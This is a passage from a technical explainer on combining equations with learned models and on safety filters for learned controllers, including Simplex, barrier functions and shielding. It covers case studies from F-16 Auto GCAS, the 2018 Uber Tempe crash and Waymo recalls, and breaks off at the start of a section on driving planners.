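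With OrthoReg, the sparsity penalty still shrinks the weight from 1 to 0.90, but the missing 0.10 becomes ordinary error instead of being absorbed by the network. An engineer could use sparse fitting only to choose the terms, then refit their coefficients without a penalty, which would give the correct weights here. Richter and Kilbertus acknowledge that such methods avoid the shrinkage, and leave combining them with OrthoReg to future work.

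The tests of OrthoReg used simulated systems, so the true equations were known. The main system was a damped pendulum with three additional forces that no candidate term could express exactly. Each equation received an F1 score, which is 1 if the equation contains exactly the right terms. Sparse equations without a network scored 0.43, a hybrid with a size penalty scored 0.61, and OrthoReg scored 0.93. OrthoReg's equations were also the shortest, averaging between three and four terms, compared with about seven for the other hybrid.

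The results for prediction are less impressive. On new swings similar to those in training, OrthoReg's simulated paths had about twelve times the squared error of the hybrid with a size penalty. OrthoReg did far better than that hybrid when Richter and Kilbertus increased all the pendulum's constants by 20%, but its predictions were still not useful. One table lists errors in the rates of change of 218 for the other hybrid and 2.45 for OrthoReg, and another lists 790 and 2 for the same test. These errors are relative to the size of the true signal, so a model that always predicted zero would score about 1.

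On a simulated predator-prey system, the methods performed about equally. On an epidemic model, OrthoReg was the worst on ordinary tests but the best when the disease's parameters changed. Its advantages on the pendulum shrank rapidly as measurement noise increased, and all the methods performed similarly once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

The guarantee covers overlap only on the training data, and Richter and Kilbertus have not proved that the two parts stay separate on other data. The guarantee also applies only to models that add the two parts together. If the network takes the equations' output as its input, as in the more accurate of the two grey-box designs for the water tanks, it can reproduce the equations' terms without incurring the penalty.

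Even a perfect separation can give a misleading equation. The pendulum's friction term is −0.2v, where v is its angular speed, and one of the additional forces is +0.15 tanh(v). In slow swings, tanh(v) is almost the same as v, so the two terms add up to about −0.05v. The penalty prevents the network from supplying anything that resembles v, so the equation has to include both effects. The friction constant would then appear to be 0.05, a quarter of its true value.

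### What a grey box costs

OrthoReg's penalty adds only 5 to 15% to the training time. Combining equations with a learner can take much more computation, and the combination is sometimes less accurate than the learner alone.

Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, predicted how much power a ship's engine must deliver. Their equation is P = cVⁿ, where V is the ship's speed through the water and the constants come from trials in calm seas. A learner then predicts the difference between this curve and the measured power, using data such as the wind and how deep the ship sits in the water. All three learners they tried had average test errors 19 to 35% larger with the curve than without it. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the error rose from 122 to 149 kilowatts. Bourchas and Papalambrou consider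 these differences small, at well under 1% of the ship's maximum power.

Bourchas and Papalambrou argue that the curve helps at speeds with little or no data. Their plots support this. A ship needs more power to go faster, but without the curve, XGBoost's predicted power often levelled off at high speeds. With the curve, it kept rising. However, a plausible shape is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the test records could not establish whether the curve helps at such speeds. They divided about 40,000 records from five months at random, so most test records probably had close neighbours in the training set, which favours a flexible learner. Holding back the fastest voyages would have tested extrapolation directly.

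How much data and computing time a grey box saves depends on how accurate it has to be. Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *From Grey-Box to Green-Box*, studied this for models that monitor structures. One case was the deck of the Tamar Bridge in England, which shifts as its cables expand in warm weather. The grey box used a straight line to relate temperature to movement and a Gaussian process to learn the rest. The recording ran from September to January, so a model trained on the early part had to extrapolate to colder weather.

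Bradley and colleagues scored the models with the usual normalised error, as in the water-tank comparison. The grey box needed only the first 10% of the recording to get below an error of 30, while a black box needed 30% and twice the training time. The black box still needed 30% to get below 10, but the grey box needed 70% and took 39% longer to train. The true relation between temperature and movement is not quite a straight line, and they suggest that subtracting the line may have left a more complicated pattern to learn.

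Their other results were just as mixed. Converting an aircraft's sensor readings into forces did not help predict the strain on its wing. A grey box for the bridge's response to wind was more accurate with any amount of data, but it had eleven adjustable settings instead of three and took longer to train. A model of how sound travels through a metal plate, which helps to locate cracks, included the plate's boundaries. It was as accurate as a standard black box with 600 measurements and trained 26 times faster. Much of that speed came from a numerical shortcut that also works without the boundaries, but the model was less accurate without them.

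Training time increased most in a study of a self-driving racing car. In *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, Zhou and Köhler (2026) began with standard equations for the car's motion and the forces on its tyres, with 16 unknown constants. The sensors measured the car's forward speed and rate of turn but not its sideways speed, so the method had to estimate that as well. Adding a network that corrected the tyre forces reduced the squared one-step error by about 31% but increased training time from 2 hours and 50 minutes to 23 hours and 40 minutes.

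Chrosniak and colleagues trained a network to supply the constants in the equations and update them from the car's recent motion. In Zhou and Köhler's comparison, this method trained much faster than the grey box, taking four minutes, and its error was about 8% lower. Zhou and Köhler suggest that the car's true parameters may change over time, while their own method assumes that they are fixed. All of these scores are for one-step prediction, not for simulating a whole lap.

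Zhou and Köhler say their grey box remains physically interpretable. However, they trained its two parts together to minimise prediction error alone, so nothing in the objective prevents the network from modelling some of the tyre forces that the equations could express. Nobody knows the real car's true constants, so it is hard to check whether this happened.

The faster method is a serial hybrid like the 1992 bioreactor, and its constants are not necessarily meaningful either. Zhou and Köhler also tested it on a simulated car with known, fixed constants. The method's constants started within 5% of the correct values, but after training they were wrong by 162% on average. The equations-only version of Zhou and Köhler's own method reduced its average error from 68% to 7.5%. A network that can adjust 16 constants at once can predict the right motion from many combinations of wrong values, whereas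 the bioreactor's network had to supply only one unknown.

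## A learned controller with a verified backup

The Simplex architecture has two complete controllers. A high-performance controller that nobody has been able to verify normally runs the system. A simpler controller that engineers have verified stands by, and a written rule determines when it takes over. Because only one acts at a time, it is clear which controller is responsible for an action, whereas it can be hard to tell how much equations and a network each contribute to a shared prediction.

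Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a short routine checks that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

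Control commands are harder to check than sorted lists, since there may be no way to tell whether a particular rudder movement was right. Sha therefore proposes a weaker test, in which a command goes ahead if the backup could still stabilise the system afterwards. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

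### Stopping in time

Consider a car that a learned controller is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can only brake. Its brakes slow the car by 5 m/s², and they take half a second to respond. The car covers 10 m during the delay and then needs

v² / (2 × 5) = 400 / 10 = 40 m

to stop, which makes 50 m in all. At 10 m/s it would need only 15 m. The combinations of speed and distance that leave enough room form the recovery set, the set of states from which the backup can still prevent the harm.

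The monitor cannot wait until the car leaves this set, because by then braking is too late. If it checks ten times a second, a car that is 51 m from the obstacle now will be 49 m away at the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup unless the state will still be in the recovery set at the next check, whatever the learned controller does in the meantime.

Returning control to the learned controller requires a stricter test than taking it away. If the learned controller took over as soon as the car re-entered the recovery set, it could drive back to the edge, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly. An engineer might require twice the stopping distance before the backup returns control.

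All of this assumes that the monitor receives the true distance. If the measurement may be wrong by 5 m, the monitor must brake at a measured 55 m, because the obstacle might be only 50 m away. If the obstacle is actually 60 m away, the car stops 10 m short of it. Each extra metre of possible error makes the monitor brake a metre earlier, so a more accurate sensor lets the learned controller get closer to an obstacle before the monitor intervenes.

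The guarantee fails if the stated bound on the error is wrong. Suppose the sensor reads 55 m when the true distance is 45 m. The car brakes as designed but still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If perception misses the obstacle, the monitor never intervenes and the car hits it at full speed. The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. On a wet road that allowed only 4 m/s², the car would need 60 m to stop, even with a perfect sensor. A proof can show that the car will stop in time if the sensor and brakes are as good as the engineer assumed, but those assumptions need testing on the actual car.

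### Two controllers on one chip

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex systems around neural networks. They were concerned about both wrong outputs and the underlying software. Networks usually run on a lot of third-party software under an operating system such as Linux, which gives attackers more to target and makes response times unpredictable.

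They therefore used a small program called a hypervisor to divide a single chip into two isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one, the "rich" domain, and can send commands to the other, the "safe" domain, which contains the backup and the monitor. Only the safe domain can control the motors.

Their first test was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motorised arm that swings round horizontally to keep the pole upright. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The backup is a standard controller whose corrections are proportional to the error. Nobody can calculate its recovery set exactly, so Nesti and colleagues looked for the largest ellipsoid that would fit inside it:

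xᵀPx < 1

P is a table of 16 numbers that a computer finds by optimisation. The value of xᵀPx is an instability index, which is close to 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the backup when the index reaches 1, and lets the network resume only when the index falls below 0.1. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

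The network was small, with 769 parameters, and had learned to balance the pole in simulation. In the run that Nesti and colleagues show, the network drives the pole towards instability after a strong push. The monitor switches to the backup, which steadies the pole, and the network then takes over again. In the slowest of 10,000 control cycles, getting a command from the network took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

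Sha wanted formal proofs for the simple controller, but the evidence here was weaker. Nesti and colleagues sampled states on the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the backup failed. They acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also left the look-ahead out of the switching test, even though they say it is necessary to guarantee stability. The processor had little spare computing time, the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and the omission caused no problems in their experiments.

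The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. Its monitor used only a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, because distances estimated from camera images are less reliable. The software reduced each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

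These zones stopped the rover in front of a wall when it approached at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyber-attack, the experimenters doubled the network's speed commands, which normally cannot exceed 1 m/s. The rover swerved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it reached the end.

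The side zones were less cautious because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues considered the smaller zones adequate because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. But that limit belonged to the untrusted part of the system, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover got through this run, but the argument for the smaller zones no longer applied.

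They list several drawbacks of the design:

- Hypervisors require specialist knowledge and tools, and the two domains have to share one chip's resources.
- On the rover, the engineers had to divide sensors and ports between the domains, which complicated testing and debugging. The safe domain needed two processor cores, compared with one for the pendulum.
- Communication between the domains adds a delay. It hardly matters in a 100-millisecond cycle but can take up a significant part of a 4-millisecond one.
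- Alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable, so the switching logic needs careful design.

The experiments are demonstrations of single runs, so they show that the mechanism can work but give no failure rate.

### Changing the action as little as possible

A Simplex switch gives the learned controller either full control or none. Other safety filters, the general name for components that check each proposed action and replace it when it would break a constraint, can make smaller corrections. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

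dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller proposed.

For the car, leaving out the half-second delay to keep the algebra short, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

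h = d − v²/10

If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/5. With α set to 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition becomes

u ≤ h/4 − 5

Suppose that the learned controller keeps asking to accelerate at 1 m/s². The filter responds as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | +5 m/s² | The request goes through unchanged |
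| 60 m | 20 | 0 | The car holds its speed |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² | The car brakes at half strength |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | The car brakes as hard as it can |

A larger α would let the car keep its speed longer and then brake harder. If the measured distance may be wrong by 5 m, the engineer subtracts 5 m from it before calculating h, so every intervention in the table happens 5 m earlier.

### Shielding

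Many agents choose among separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve, instead of adjusting a continuous quantity. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a filter for such agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The engineer writes the constraint in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time, and supplies a simplified model of the agent's surroundings.

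A program then treats safety as a game between the agent and its surroundings, which the agent wins if the constraint holds forever. The program works out in advance every state from which the agent can win whatever its surroundings do. These states are the recovery set, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall.

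The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Both methods also work during training, when an agent would otherwise have to discover dangerous actions by trying them. Engineers can often build a small shield for a very complicated learner, because the shield's model of the environment has to cover only what matters to the constraint. But the model must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do. For example, if the model leaves out brake failure, the shield gives no protection when the brakes fail.

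### A filter on a robot arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a barrier-function filter to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Such models are end-to-end policies with no explicit representation of free space, so they cannot by themselves guarantee that the arm will avoid an unfamiliar obstacle.

The filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth measurements. It then solves Poisson's equation for a function h that is zero on the surfaces of obstacles and positive in the space between them. It enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and any object in the gripper, while following the model's intended path as closely as it can.

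Wilkinson and colleagues tested each method in 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks with obstacles. The earlier filter in the table protects only the gripper, and against only one obstacle.

| Method | Task success | Attempts without a collision | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| New filter, ignoring held objects | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
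| New filter | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

Without a filter, the robot hit something in more than 60% of its successful attempts. The new filter prevented most collisions and slightly raised the overall success rate, partly because a collision can ruin a task. With the earlier filter, the robot had three times as many collisions as with the new one but completed more tasks. The earlier filter had some advantage because the simulator specified which obstacle to avoid, which a vision-language model would normally identify.

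In one group of tasks, which varied the object to pick up, the new filter cut the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, although success without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. The filter corrects the arm's next movement but does not plan a detour. Some failures occurred because the filter had pushed the arm off its path and the model then directed the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

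Nearly 9% of attempts still had a collision, although a filter that covers the whole arm should in principle prevent them all. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons: some obstacles were never in view, held objects slipped in the gripper, and the simulator sometimes registered contact before the visible surfaces met. In the first two cases, the filter received incomplete or incorrect information, even though the simulated sensors had no noise.

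They also ran the filter on a real arm that moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. The arm completed the task twice in a continuous trial without a collision. The software used a learned object detector to find the banana and the bowl, then erased them from the map of obstacles so that the arm could touch them. This means a learned component can suspend the constraint. If the detector drew its box around a person's hand, the filter would no longer prevent the arm from hitting the hand.

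*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) relies even more on the learned part. It identifies the intended target from the vision-language-action model's own attention, which shows which parts of the image most influence the model's output, and treats everything else as an obstacle. This is fast enough to repeat at every step, whereas filters that use a separate vision-language model can consult it only at the start, so they lose track of moving obstacles. But the filter and the controller can now make the same mistake. If the model attends to the wrong object, the arm moves towards it and the filter allows the contact.

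### Experience in flight

US Air Force F-16s have carried a safety filter since 2014, though it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, but the pilot can override it.

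Auto GCAS has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to Lockheed Martin. One was a student who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Fighter Sweep reports that his instructor called on him three times to recover, and that the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive from 8,760 feet at 652 knots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

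The U.S. Air Force required the system to act only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a filter with a wide margin would keep interrupting them. Intervening late requires accurate information, which the system gets from GPS and the stored map. Such information is easier to get about the ground than about most obstacles because the ground stays still. AFRL had more trouble with other aircraft, which move. In 2017, it successfully flight-tested a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, but could not put it into service because there was no suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions.

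The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 on which the Air Force tests learned controllers. Its main protection is a system of "safety trips" that, according to The Air Current, was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, and then slowly get better. He rated each of the flight tests as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

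Learned pilots first flew the aircraft in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In 2023 the learned pilots fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in the programme and says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but does not show how often the automatic trips intervened.

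More recent tests have given the learned part more to do. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) reports 27 interceptions of a real jet over eight flights. The learned pilot located its target from live infrared data, whereas earlier tests used simulated target data. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes tests in April 2026 of additional safety rules that hold an autonomous aircraft to limits its operators set. The safety trips protect the aircraft by keeping it within its flight limits, but they do not ensure that it has found the right target.

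### Harms that are hard to measure

A written filter needs a boundary defined by quantities the system can measure or estimate, such as distance, speed and height. Many harms, such as humiliating a customer or frightening a child, have no obvious boundary of this kind, so a filter might reliably prevent collisions but still allow worse harms.

When engineers can't measure a danger directly, they can sometimes limit something measurable instead. Sha discusses an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, yet the whole system has to be safe. The pump may be unable to measure how close the patient is to an overdose, but it can limit the amount it delivers per hour. This limit is easy to read and check, but it is only a rough substitute for measuring the danger, since a dose that is safe for most patients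 could kill an unusually sensitive one.

Constraints can also cover more than forbidden places. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The valve's current position alone doesn't show whether this rule has been broken, but adding a timer to the state makes the rule checkable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends Simplex-style checks, which usually concern collisions and road boundaries, to whether a vehicle can still complete its mission. The framework tests whether a command would leave the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its budget. Somebody still has to define each constraint in measurable terms.

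A more radical approach is to learn the boundary too. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters on constraints stated in ordinary language. The filters reduced collisions, but the image-based versions still had high collision rates on a grabbing task and a wiping task. Wilkinson and colleagues object that such filters depend on the accuracy of a learned model and so cannot provide an independent guarantee in new situations. The filters are also harder to check, because the boundary they actually enforce is inside a network.

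## The 2018 Tempe crash and the link between perception and planning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's driving software, with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. The software tracked her until the impact, but before the last 1.5 seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

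*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. It describes what the software recorded at each moment and the rules it followed, so readers can trace most of the failure step by step.

### From detection to impact

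The car detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to assign the object an expected goal. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's plan.

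Two further rules mattered a great deal. When an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. It also gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Distance from impact point | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other | Stationary |
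| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

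NTSB gives the distances of 107 and 74 metres, and the others follow approximately from the recorded speeds.

Calculating a velocity requires at least two positions. If the woman was walking at 1.5 m/s, two positions recorded half a second apart would have shown her moving 75 centimetres across the road. But each time the software gave her a new label, it had only one position to work with, so it treated her as standing still.

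Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to have a few tenths of a second of history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist normally would. It is hard to tell how much of the error came from the short history and how much from the assumed goal.

The software also could not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously labelled them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one. Adding the missing goal would therefore not have helped unless the labelling had also improved.

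### How much room the car had

The car covered the 107 metres in 5.6 seconds, at an average of 19 m/s. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and from that speed it would need

19² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 m

to stop. That is too optimistic, because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² for each second. It would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would travel about 24 metres in that time. It would then need another 14 metres to stop, which makes 38 in all, still barely a third of the distance available at first detection.

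For most of the approach, the car was travelling at nearly 20 m/s and would have needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits. It was 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction even then would have let it stop in time.

A second later, the software planned to steer to the right of what it took to be a stationary object. Then, 0.3 seconds later, it reclassified the woman as a bicycle and placed her fully in the car's path, so it could no longer steer around her. Stopping in the remaining 22 metres would have required braking at about 8.5 m/s², more than the software could use.

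Uber's rule for such emergencies suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. No alert sounded when the second began. When it ended, the software was to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

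The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s). It had slowed a little by then, but mainly because its route turned right at the next junction.

The one-second rule looks like the worst of these decisions, but removing it alone would probably have achieved little. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with the braking building up as slowly as its limits required, the car would still have been going at 15 or 16 m/s when it reached her. After the crash Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² per second. With that limit, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s. (Both figures assume that the brakes respond instantly.)

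### The other protections

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It might have served as an independent backup, like the second controller in a Simplex design, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

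Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo said its system could detect pedestrians and cyclists only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course at the same speed as in the crash, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

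That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

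But the NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Because of this tendency, people may supervise a more reliable system less attentively. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors included the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

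### Sorting the faults

The NTSB does not specify which parts of the software Uber trained and which it wrote by hand. Judging from its descriptions, a trained network probably labeled the clusters of lidar points, as is usual, and a person probably chose the one-second delay and wrote it into the code.

| Fault | Probable type | What Uber changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Learned perception | Newer software labelled her correctly in a simulation |
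| A new label erased the tracking history | Interface | The software keeps earlier positions |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Written rule | Uber added that goal |
| The software suppressed braking for one second | Written rule | Uber removed the delay |
| It did not brake hard merely to soften a collision | Written rule | It now does |
| Braking built up slowly | Written rule | Uber raised the limit |
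| Volvo's emergency brake was off | Interface between two systems | Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority |

The first row may not belong entirely to learned perception. In one passage, the NTSB says the software did not label the pedestrian as a pedestrian because it made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it treats the missing label and the missing goal as separate limitations, and says the software could identify pedestrians in general.

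The erased history is a fault in the interface between perception and planning, because either could seem reasonable alone. Perception is allowed to revise a label when it gets better data, and a planner might sensibly start again when a new object appears. But the software treated a new label as a new object, so it discarded the woman's position from a second earlier, which was still correct whether she was labeled a vehicle or a bicycle.

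### What readable rules contributed

Most of the faults in the table were in rules that an engineer could have read before the crash. Some were deliberate design choices, since the software suppressed braking as Uber intended.

The missing pedestrian goal is harder to excuse. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for this. The company knew that pedestrians crossed this way, but its software had no rule for it, and being able to read the rules helps little if nobody compares them with what happens on the road.

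Readable rules did make the investigation much more informative. The NTSB could explain why the predicted path kept restarting and why the car did not brake, and Uber could change the rules responsible. But the report does not explain what in the sensor data led the software to label the woman a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. It says that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

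Investigators also needed the recorded labels and predicted paths, which Uber supplied. Without these records, they would have had to guess which rules had applied, and if they had seen only a video of the crash, they might have concluded that the car had failed to detect the pedestrian.

Uber ran the same scenario through its revised software. The simulated car recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, and avoided her. Because the test included all the changes at once, it does not show which were essential. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so that result is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

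### Driving incidents in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled the software in 3,067 driverless cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. In an August 2025 release, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

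As in Tempe, a prediction about another road user led to the wrong action. Here, however, the feature had been present before without causing this behaviour. Tests with the old predictor would have found nothing wrong, but changing the predictor made the feature's behaviour unsafe.

The first known incident took place on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and all the affected cars had new software by 17 November. The software no longer prioritizes keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

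But the incidents continued. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while it was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, and the investigation has not yet determined the probable cause. But the recorded exchange shows that the car acted on a person's wrong answer, a different failure from the one Waymo had repaired.

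According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo's explanation of the original fault may well be right, but it evidently did not cover every way its cars could pass a school bus.

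The stated cause of a second recall is less definite. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning fault, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception fault. The remedy addresses both and also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

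These cases suggest that learned software makes causes harder to establish, though the evidence is weak. Investigators gave the clearest explanations when a fault involved a named rule or a recorded message, and the vaguest when the fault may have been in recognition. But neither recall report specifies which components were learned, and a recall form is much shorter than an accident investigation. The field for describing the cause is also blank in both reports, so Waymo's engineers may know more than they wrote down.

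## Rule-based and learned planners in self-driving cars

The car in the Tempe crash chose its path by rules that investigators could read afterwards. A learned planner loses most of this transparency but may drive better. Researchers have compared the two kinds by running many planners of each through the same simulated traffic.

### Modular and end-to-end software

Modular driving software, like Uber's, has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Engineers train perception on images in which people have marked the objects, and prediction on recordings of how traffic moved. The planner may be a set of written rules or another neural network.

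End-to-end software learns to turn sensor data directly into a path. It usually learns by imitation, in which training adjusts the network until its path resembles the one a human driver took. Some developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and a written formula rewards or penalises the results.

Many end-to-end models still have recognisable stages. UniAD, a research model, has stages that track objects, map the road and forecast traffic, but they were trained together. Its planner uses the stages' internal numbers instead of a finished list of objects.

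### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

The nuPlan simulator, built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, tests only the planner. It gives the planner the true position of every object and a detailed map, so perception errors don't affect the results.

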